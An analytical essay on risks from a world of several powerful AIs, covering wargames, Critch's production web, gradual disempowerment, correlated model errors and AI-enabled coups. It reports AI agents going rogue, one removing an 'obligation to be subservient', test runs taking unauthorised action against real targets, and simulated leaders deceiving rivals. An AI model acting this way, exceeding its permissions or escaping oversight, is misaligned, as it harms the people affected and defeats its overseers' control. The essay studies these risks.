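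The race in the model ends when one team wins, but in a multipolar world several teams finish, and each of their AIs has to be safe. Several teams often finished in *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies competing over AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep its choices secret. The most advanced technology in the game is an AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

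Several teams often built this AI on the final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its own AI was safe, and if any was not, the story ended badly. If three AIs each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51 per cent. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A few groups agreed to slow down or to develop the AI together, but usually at least one party cheated.

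The games are poor evidence of how often these things would really happen. The rules rewarded winning, and the designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had also designed the game, and they had filed reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. Still, many of the players worked on AI or were training to, and they knew the arguments for waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best results when players recognised the problem early, built up trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

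### Competition that nobody steers

A catastrophe might not need a race to a finish line at all. In his essay, Critch describes a "production web", a group of automated companies that gradually stops serving people:

1. Competing developers sell an AI that can manage a company. Managers use it to automate most of their own work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other and with robotic manufacturers. Eventually they can operate without anything from outside the group.
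3. One of them builds an AI engineer that improves the AI manager. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.
4. The companies aim, roughly, to produce as much as possible, and people enjoy very cheap goods. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records they need to understand what the companies are doing.
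5. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. Nobody can win a case against them in court, because consumers seem to benefit.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They no longer need to please anyone, and they slowly use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on.

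Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting a single company would change little if its competitors carried on.

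Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the companies would want production for its own sake. A company whose AIs were aligned with its shareholders would also automate and produce as efficiently as it could, but for the shareholders' benefit. Competition may force companies to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. If food or oxygen were running out, AIs loyal to people would work as hard to secure them as other AIs worked to build factories. A loyal AI chief executive would also warn its board about the danger ahead.

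Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop consulting it on decisions because the meetings slow the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board might insist because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree to do so. Even a process that preserves 99.99 per cent of what people value at each step would leave practically nothing after a million steps.

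Much of this disagreement is about how much it costs a company to serve people. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival of the same size spends some of its income on its owners. If the rival grows by 9.9 per cent a year, it will still be 91 per cent as large as the first company after a century, but if it grows by 7.5 per cent, it will be only a tenth as large. Christiano thinks the cost of preserving human values is tiny. Critch accepts this for the long run, but thinks companies that ignore those values could gain a decisive advantage early on.

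Even a company a tenth the size of its competitor could support its owners well, unless the competitor took what it had. Christiano therefore expects the harm to come mainly from insecure property rights or from war between blocs that save at different rates. Another participant in the discussion suggested that owners could ask well-aligned AIs to work out how the companies should cooperate. This could solve the boards' problem, as long as they asked before handing over control.

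Christiano's reply also depends on people continuing to own the companies and being able to enforce their ownership. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence even if no AI tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them.

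If AIs do the work, these reasons weaken. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster competitors. Firms and students invest less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, which makes AI even more necessary. Companies that get rich from AI can lobby against laws that would protect human workers, so as people lose influence in the economy, they also lose it in politics.

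Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing them. Much of their argument depends on competition, because those who refuse to automate lose ground to competitors who automate. A power without rivals could keep people in charge without this risk, though it might not want to.

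Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that people would resist losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down. In the past, people have formed their own views about new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed how they developed. Jedlička expects a "social singularity", a major disruption that begins before the most advanced AI arrives, as people react to the prospect of it.

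This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would slide into powerlessness without noticing. But Jedlička expects the reaction to include serious social conflict. Resistance would also have to succeed in many countries at about the same time, because a country that restrained its automated companies might fall behind one that did not, as in Critch's third version of the production web.

### One destructive owner among many

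Even if most owners of powerful AIs are careful and well governed, one that is not could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten owners each have a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe, whether on purpose, by accident or by losing control of their AI. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. Over ten years, the yearly risk is taken 100 times, ten for each owner, and the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. To keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent, each owner's yearly risk would have to be about one in ten thousand.

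These figures are invented, and changing the assumptions changes the result greatly.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent owners, 1% each | 9.6% | 63% |
| A hundred independent owners, 1% each | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Ten owners that all fail together or not at all, 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten owners, with an even chance that the risk is 0.1% for all of them or 1.9% for all of them | 9.2% | 47% |
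| Ten independent owners, 1% each, and a defence that stops nine attempts in ten | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Nine independent owners, 0.1% each, after the others disable a tenth whose risk was 9.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Shared causes of failure lower the chance that something goes wrong. If one flaw would make every AI fail at once, ten owners are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. But such a failure would be worse, because no working AI would be left to stop the others. The unknown difficulty of alignment is a less extreme shared cause. In the fourth row, alignment may turn out to be fairly easy for everyone or fairly hard for everyone. The average risk per owner is still 1 per cent, but the ten-year figure falls from 63 to 47 per cent because the failures are concentrated in the case where alignment is hard.

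Good defences help more, as long as they work against whatever attack the destructive owner uses. A defence that stops nine in ten known kinds of attack might stop no attacks of an unfamiliar kind. An attacker that survives a failed attempt can also try again, and repeated attempts gradually cancel the benefit of the defence.

Policing is most effective when the risk is concentrated. In the last row, the average owner started with a 1 per cent risk, just as in the first, but nearly all of the danger came from one owner. The others could remove most of the risk by disabling that owner's AI. To do so, they would have to identify the right owner in time and be strong enough to act without starting a war. They would have to do this repeatedly unless a developer had permanently stopped new projects.

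The history of nuclear weapons suggests that 1 per cent a year may be too pessimistic for owners that fear retaliation. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If five states had each had a 1 per cent chance of using one every year, the chance of no use in 80 years would be less than 2 per cent. However, Payne (2026) warns in *AI Arms and Influence* that this record may be misleading, since it is short and contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. The threat of retaliation also can't prevent accidents. And an open-weight model can have far more users than there are nuclear states. If a thousand owners each had a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, their combined risk would be 9.5 per cent a year.

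Some of this risk already exists in a mild form, because leading developers do not fully control their own AIs. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of its agents going rogue, the first under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

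Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could complete cybersecurity tasks when agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

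AISI tested the models without their usual safety filters. As Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither model was commercially available in that form. The rate of about one run in twelve therefore doesn't show how often the models would misbehave for ordinary customers, and nobody can convert it into a yearly chance of catastrophe. Anthropic has also described four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. An AI in that position may do harm because it has false information about where it is.

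The incidents do weaken two of the more hopeful assumptions in the table. Models from two developers misbehaved in the same set of tests, so their failures may share causes. And other owners can't police a rogue AI that its own developer takes months to notice. But detection may improve. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour and began adding real-time monitoring.

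### Why AIs might fight instead of making a deal

Suppose, as in the earlier bargain, that AIs A and B want resources worth 100, and that a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. Some way of dividing them would then leave both AIs better off than fighting, but very capable AIs could still fail to agree on one.

Private information is one reason competing AIs might go to war. Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 100, and A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. If B is weak, A would win a war 90 per cent of the time, and B would accept an offer of 8. If B is strong, A would win only half the time, and B would refuse anything below 40. If A offers 40, B accepts in either case and A keeps 60. If A offers 8, a weak B accepts, which leaves A with 92, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 40. The low offer is therefore worth 66 to A on average, so A does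 better by making it, even though it leads to war half the time.

If B is strong, saying so might not convince A, because a weak B would say the same thing. B might have to reveal a secret weapon to prove its claim, and A could then prepare against it. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because an AI that is better at detecting bluffs may face one that is better at bluffing.

A second problem is that a power may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but B's AI is improving so quickly that A's chance will fall to 30 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 56 to A. Fighting next year would be worth 56 to B, so B could then demand at least that much and leave A with no more than 44. Unless A would gain a lot from another year of peace, it will attack now, even though both sides agree about the odds. B would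 promise not to use its future strength, but A has no reason to believe it. Rapid progress in AI could make such shifts in power unusually large and sudden.

Threats can also cause wars that nobody wants. Suppose A and B are equally strong, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Before negotiating, each can bind itself to fight unless it gets 55. If only one does so, the other accepts 45, because that is better than fighting. If neither does, they split the resources equally, 50 each. If both do, they fight. Suppose each has to choose without seeing the other's choice. If each binds itself half the time, neither can do better by changing how often it does so, and they fight a quarter of the time. They could avoid war if one always made the threat and the other always gave in, but each would want to be the one making the threat.

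Advanced AIs might overcome these problems by inspecting each other's code or by building a joint successor to enforce a deal. Inspection would reveal hidden strength, and the successor would make promises about the future believable. But the AIs would need these tools before a crisis began. An AI that could make unbreakable promises could also make unbreakable threats, so this ability would prevent wars only if the AIs agreed on terms before either bound itself to a demand.

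Simulations by Payne provide some evidence of how today's language models handle such crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual move. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

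At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The models also gave misleading signals. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at medium stakes it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it became far more aggressive in the eight games with a deadline and won six. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not predict the change. When Claude played a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn and the game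 ended on the seventh, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using them.

The setting encouraged some of this aggression. Every game had a winner, and in some scenarios Payne told a model that its opportunity might not come again, which gave it a reason to strike before the balance of power shifted. He also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The results are evidence that current models can deceive and misjudge each other, but weaker evidence of how likely a real AI would be to start a nuclear war.

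A larger test found much less aggression in single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. No model chose actual use more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

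Part of the difference comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. That is still far below 95 per cent, and Payne's rules and scenarios probably account for much of the remaining gap. But the calculation shows how an AI that almost always chooses restraint could start a war if it faced enough crises.

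Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Even the owner of such an AI, with full access to it, could not be sure what it would do in a crisis. A rival would know even less, and would have to decide how much to offer the AI.

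## Whether several AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the timing model of attack and defence, prefer a world of several AIs mainly because of a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a very large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They tentatively conclude that humanity is more likely to survive in a world with many AIs.

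The advocates are less certain about a world with only ten AIs. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, independent of the others, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If the ten are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is still 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI. The argument therefore depends on how closely the AIs' failures are linked, and on how much a few aligned AIs could do for people.

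### Why the AIs may fail together

Developers build their AIs in similar ways, so whatever makes one AI's alignment fail may make the others' fail too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques and seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. One condition is a sudden jump in capability past the level at which a technique works. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions, although they also found notable differences. For example, many developers now train their models on human ratings of the models' answers. If this stopped working once AIs could fool the raters, it might fail for all those developers at about the same time.

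A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft thought it unlikely that exactly one AI in ten would be friendly. The commenter expected the chance of aligning an AI to rise steeply as alignment methods improve. In that case, the AIs built with the best methods of a given period would be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned.

Researchers have measured how often today's models make the same mistakes, though nobody can yet measure how closely the alignment of very powerful AIs is linked. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics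 problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests that the causes are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, all of which could affect alignment too. The correlation may also grow as AIs improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

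The average correlation between the errors of Kohli's models was 0.39. The next table uses this figure to illustrate partly correlated failures among ten AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| How the AIs' alignment is linked | Correlation between pairs | Chance that at least one is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 65% |
| A 39% chance that all ten turn out alike, otherwise independent | 0.39 | 44% |
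| A 22% chance that current methods work, giving each AI a 45% chance; otherwise all fail | 0.39 | 22% |
| All ten always turn out alike | 1 | 10% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation between pairs, but the chance in one is twice that in the other. Chen proves more generally that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together. So even if we had a good measure of how similar any two AIs are, we would still be uncertain about the chance that at least one is aligned.

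Wrong answers are also different from bad goals, since two models might misread the same sentence and still treat people very differently. Experiments with games have found that models from different developers vary in how readily they cooperate. The figure of 0.39 is therefore only an example, but shared data and methods give good reason to expect a chance well below 65 per cent.

### How many aligned AIs people would need

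One aligned AI among ten might be able to warn people, repair their computer systems and develop vaccines, but it might also be too weak to stop the other nine. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that enough of the AIs would have to be aligned, but not how many. The next table shows how much the required number matters if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. The last three columns give the chance that enough of the ten AIs are aligned.

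| Chance that each AI is aligned | One dominant AI | Ten AIs, one aligned is enough | Ten AIs, five must be aligned | Ten AIs, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |

If five of the ten AIs must be aligned to protect everyone, having ten is much worse than having one when alignment is hard, and better when it is easy. In the original thought experiment, where alignment is hard, ten AIs are safer than one only if a small minority of aligned AIs can protect everyone. If the ten always turned out alike, every figure in a row would equal the figure for one dominant AI.

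How many aligned AIs people need depends largely on the offence-defence balance. Human societies remain fairly safe despite having criminals because everyone else can restrain them. Aligned AIs could restrain misaligned ones in the same way if defence were about as easy as attack. Some AIs might also be so evenly matched that people could decide a conflict between them by helping one side, even though people could not defeat either side without help.

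In a discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are deadly, and wanted people to draw as few as possible. The commenter thought that attackers would have the advantage, because people die easily and will give up a great deal to protect their families, and that an aligned AGI's three-month head start over a misaligned one would therefore not help much.

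One of the essay's authors replied that a single responsible company could improve everyone's chances. It might share an alignment method that works for very capable AIs, or show convincingly that standard training produces power-seeking AIs. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. A government might use the evidence to stop other developers, but the commenter considered this a form of central control. The author thought that for the next few years one good developer would help more than one bad developer would hurt, but that this could easily reverse once AIs could design weapons that could end the world.

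### Correcting mistakes and catching them

If one AI takes control of everything, people may have no chance to correct a mistake in its goals. With several AIs, people could learn from a badly aligned one and build a better successor, as long as the first did not cause a catastrophe. Nearly all difficult engineering has relied on such trial and error. In 2015, alignment researchers had never seen a model like GPT-4 and could hardly have designed a method for controlling it. Developers later found methods that work reasonably well by testing them on earlier models.

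Suppose the first powerful AI has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, and developers halve that chance with each new generation. If a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe one time in five, the total risk over all generations is about 32 per cent, which is much better than a 90 per cent chance of permanent rule by a misaligned AI. If it causes a catastrophe half the time, the total risk is 66 per cent. But if developers learn nothing and the chance of misalignment stays at 90 per cent, the risk over ten generations is 86 per cent even at the lower rate of catastrophe.

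Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough not to need human approval. A single project could also learn by trial and error while its AIs were still too weak to take over. Having several AIs is an advantage here only if powerful systems still make mistakes that people can survive and recognise.

AIs might also catch each other's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

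p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families helped less than people often assume. When they read the models' internal activity one way, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they used another method, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

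The formula helps explain this. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces them to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate checker can therefore be more useful than one that differs more from the model it checks. In Kohli's tests, too, the best single model did about as well as the panel of nine, or better. None of these models was trying to deceive people, and AIs that were trying to might cover for each other.

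A single owner could also have several differently trained AIs check one another, but might not bother. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that one organisation would usually spend less on searching for faults than many organisations together. Companies that compete for customers have an extra reason to find and publicise each other's failures.

### Who would control a dominant AI

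So far, "aligned" has meant aligned with humanity. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could make the owner a dictator. Davidson, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has argued that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AIs that do their work could remove this protection in three ways:

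- A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal only to that leader.
- A developer could secretly train AIs to serve one person, and the armed forces and government might then adopt them.
- A small group could keep the best AI to itself and use its superior hacking, planning or weapons design to overpower everyone else.

The Forethought essay explains why having several projects makes secret loyalties and exclusive access harder. Rival developers have the expertise to discover a hidden loyalty and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each developer to sell its best systems, which gives other people access to them. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Its founders could write rules to limit it, but its leaders could change those rules later, and they could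 not simply decide to have competitors.

Forethought's best guess is that merging all Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought stresses that this is very uncertain. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up its own work. A single project could have better security, but it would be a more tempting target. The commenter with the urn gave an example in which hackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into one central project. With three projects and a 33 per cent chance against each, they would have a 70 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

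This comparison is about the number of projects in the West. Rivalry between countries does not protect people from their own government. If the United States and China each had one state-controlled AI project, the world would be multipolar, but both governments could use their AIs to make opposition at home impossible. Several owners in the same country would protect better against a coup, provided they were independent and none could quickly overpower the rest, but there would also be more people who might attempt a coup.

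A coup could also end with an AI in charge. In a discussion of AI-enabled coups, one commenter pointed out that people who use AIs to seize power must trust them to carry out the coup and may be unable to control them afterwards. If the AIs had goals of their own, the attempt could give them an opportunity to take power themselves.

Duettmann adds several objections to a single global power. It might permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Like other large institutions, it might stagnate and drift from its purpose. Competition to lead it would favour ruthless people. One accident or successful attack could disable the technology everyone depended on. Rivals might also start a catastrophic war to prevent it from forming. As evidence, Duettmann says that concentrated power has often led to totalitarian rule, while institutions that divide power have been more resilient.

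The danger of a preventive war is a reason not to try to create a single power, but it is little evidence of how safe the world would be once such a power existed. History is an imperfect guide to that, because no government has ever ruled the whole world, and past dictators depended on human supporters. But AIs that never refuse orders would remove one of the main limits on past dictators, so the historical record may understate the danger of a single power.

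Duettmann concludes only that a multipolar world may be the lesser evil and deserves more attention. She also lists its dangers, including the spread of biological weapons and repeated attempts at takeover. She proposes, among other things, giving people AIs that represent their interests, find partners for agreements and help everyone keep to them. If this worked, competing groups could solve shared problems without a central ruler.

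### What a single good AI could do

The most hopeful case for one AI assumes that it is well aligned and that whoever directs it, if anyone, is trustworthy. Such an AI could stop dangerous projects, prevent wars and remove the competitive pressure on developers to cut safety. It could also protect people everywhere, whereas an aligned AI with nine rivals might have to spend most of its resources defending itself.

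Some people hope that a group of countries, rather than one ruler, can establish a safe order. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Some of its supporters want American-led democracies to build it first and use their lead to persuade other countries not to build dangerous AI, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine assumes people can control a superintelligence, and that it is not clear the winning state would remain stable.

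The promise would also be hard to enforce. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened to the rest of the world and would share power only if it chose to. People outside the project would therefore depend on its leaders' goodwill, or on binding rules set before it became dominant.

Competition could also weaken alignment that was good at first, if AIs that spend effort on helping people are outcompeted by those that don't. AIs also learn from each other, which might change their values even if no one wanted that. A dominant AI would have no competitors, so it could take as long as it needed to check each successor. But if its own values changed, no other AI would be strong enough to correct it.

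Several AIs also bring a continuing risk of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die in long conflicts between AIs even if many of the AIs were aligned, and that this might make a single gamble on one AI the safer choice. Suppose one dominant AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe forever, while a group of AIs has an 80 per cent chance of being safe at first, followed by a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year. People's chance of having survived would be higher with the group for about 47 years, and lower after that. If the yearly risk fell quickly enough as institutions improved, the group could remain the better choice permanently.

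### Which beliefs decide the matter

Let q be the chance that an AI is aligned with its owner, and t the chance that an owner with control of the whole world would rule well. A world with a single AI then turns out well with probability q × t. Let w be the chance that several owners with aligned AIs would avoid a catastrophic war, ruinous competition and dictatorship. If the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, a world with several AIs turns out well with probability q × w.

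Since q appears in both expressions, the difficulty of alignment no longer affects which world is better. Several AIs are safer if w is greater than t. Someone who thinks several owners would have a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster should prefer several AIs if they give a dominant owner a 50 per cent chance of ruling well. If they put that chance at 90 per cent, they should prefer one AI, provided the estimate applies to the owner likely to win.

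If the AIs' failures are independent, alignment difficulty and the offence-defence balance matter again. Suppose q is 10 per cent and one aligned AI can protect everyone. Several AIs then turn out well with probability 0.65 × w, compared with 0.1 × t for one, so several are safer if w is more than about a sixth of t. Now suppose q is 90 per cent but a single misaligned AI can destroy everyone. Several AIs then turn out well with probability 0.35 × w, compared with 0.9 × t for one, so one is safer if t is more than about two fifths of w.

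Today's models make similar errors, which suggests that powerful AIs may well fail together. If so, having several would add little protection against misalignment, and the best reason to want several would be distrust of whoever might control a single one. Wanting several for that reason also requires believing that their owners could coexist without a disaster, which is easier to believe if defence takes few resources and the owners can keep agreements.

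## How to divide effort between preventing such a world and managing it

People who work on AI safety can choose where to put their time and money, though not whether the world ends up with one dominant AI or several. Some try to prevent a world of several powerful, poorly controlled AIs, and others try to make such a world less dangerous in case it arises.

*Prevention* means lowering the chance of such a world. Governments could pause the riskiest research, limit it by treaty, restrict sales of advanced chips, or merge the leading companies into one joint project. Developers could secure their model weights so that theft doesn't add to the number of owners. *Management* means lowering the danger once several such AIs exist. Engineers can fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, and health agencies can prepare for engineered diseases. Researchers can study how AIs with different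 owners might avoid conflict. Governments can monitor what AIs do, make developers pay for the harm they cause, and build institutions to settle disputes.

Many measures help with both prevention and management. Good security keeps model weights away from rival governments, which limits the number of AI powers. It also keeps them away from criminals, which is useful however many powers there are. Devices that report what a chip is doing could verify compliance with a pause now and with a treaty between AIs later.

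### A simple model of the choice

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let q be the chance of a multipolar outcome, m the risk of catastrophe within it, and o the risk otherwise. The total risk is

q × m + (1 − q) × o

Prevention that cuts q by δ lowers the total by δ × (m − o), while management that cuts m by ε lowers it by q × ε. Suppose q is 0.7, o is 0.2, and a given budget could cut either q by 0.02 or m by 0.01.

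| Risk in a multipolar world (m) | Total risk | Gain from prevention | Gain from management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.55 | 44.5% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.8 | 62% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

Managing a multipolar world is worth more than preventing it if that world is only slightly more dangerous than a world with a single dominant AI, and preventing it is worth more if it is far more dangerous. For someone who thinks a single dominant AI would be the greater danger, prevention has negative value because it makes the worse outcome more likely.

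The result also depends on how much anyone can change q. If the same budget could cut q by only 0.005, management would always be the better choice, because prevention would save at most 0.4 points even if a multipolar world meant certain catastrophe. A small research group probably has less influence over the number of AI powers than over the quality of a given defence. A government that controls chip exports may have a lot of influence over both.

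The first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later, so it rarely makes sense to spend everything on one approach. Suppose the gain from each approach grows with the square root of its share of the budget. When m is 0.8, the best split is about 75 per cent for prevention and 25 per cent for management, which saves 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 if the whole budget goes to prevention. When m is 0.3, prevention should get about 8 per cent.

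### If many uncontrolled AIs would be fatal

Yudkowsky thinks humanity would not survive many owners having powerful AGI, which puts m close to 1. He also expects alignment to be too hard for the first developer to solve in time, so o is high too. Prevention would then reduce the risk only slightly, because a single unaligned AI would be nearly as deadly as several. If m is 0.99 and o is 0.95, cutting q by 0.02 lowers the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

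People with these beliefs gain much more by stopping everyone, including the leader, from building such an AI. An extra 2 per cent chance of a successful worldwide ban would save about 2 points. Reducing the number of AI powers helps them mainly if the one that remains is much safer than the rest, as advocates of a pivotal act hope.

### Alignment research as a priority in either world

Alignment research can lower both m and o. If it cuts each by 0.01, it lowers the overall risk by one percentage point whatever q is, so a researcher can pursue it without knowing how many AIs there will be. Christiano's reply to the production web story supports this priority, because he expects that AIs loyal to people would protect food and oxygen even while their owners compete.

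Some alignment researchers aim for a low *alignment tax*, meaning the extra time, money or computing power needed to make an AI safe. A low tax makes a careful developer more likely to win if only one is going to, and makes all developers more likely to take the precautions if many are going to succeed. Companies might all accept 1 per cent more training time, but they are much less likely to accept a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of testing.

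But coordination may get harder as AI becomes more profitable. A few small laboratories might agree to spend 10 per cent more on safety, but a company worth a trillion dollars would fight to keep that money. On the other hand, a slow takeoff would probably include small accidents that frighten customers and regulators, and companies that expect this have a reason to be careful.

A slow takeoff also doesn't mean that alignment research can wait. Even a ten-year takeoff might be too short if researchers needed most of that time to find a solution and every important developer then needed years to adopt it.

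### The case for work on many AIs at once

Critch does not think aligning individual AIs will be enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes two ways to intervene in a process like the production web. People could give every AI a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or they could reduce the competitive pressure and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with each other. He calls both valuable and arguably necessary.

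Critch's example of the group walking to a restaurant suggests why the second approach might sometimes be easier. One person may refuse to leave the group, but the whole group may agree to go somewhere else. Similarly, a company that would never slow down alone might accept a rule that slows all its competitors too. Economists call designing such rules *mechanism design*. Critch wants researchers to find out how much competitive pressure each industry can safely tolerate, and what companies would have to see before they trusted a more cooperative arrangement.

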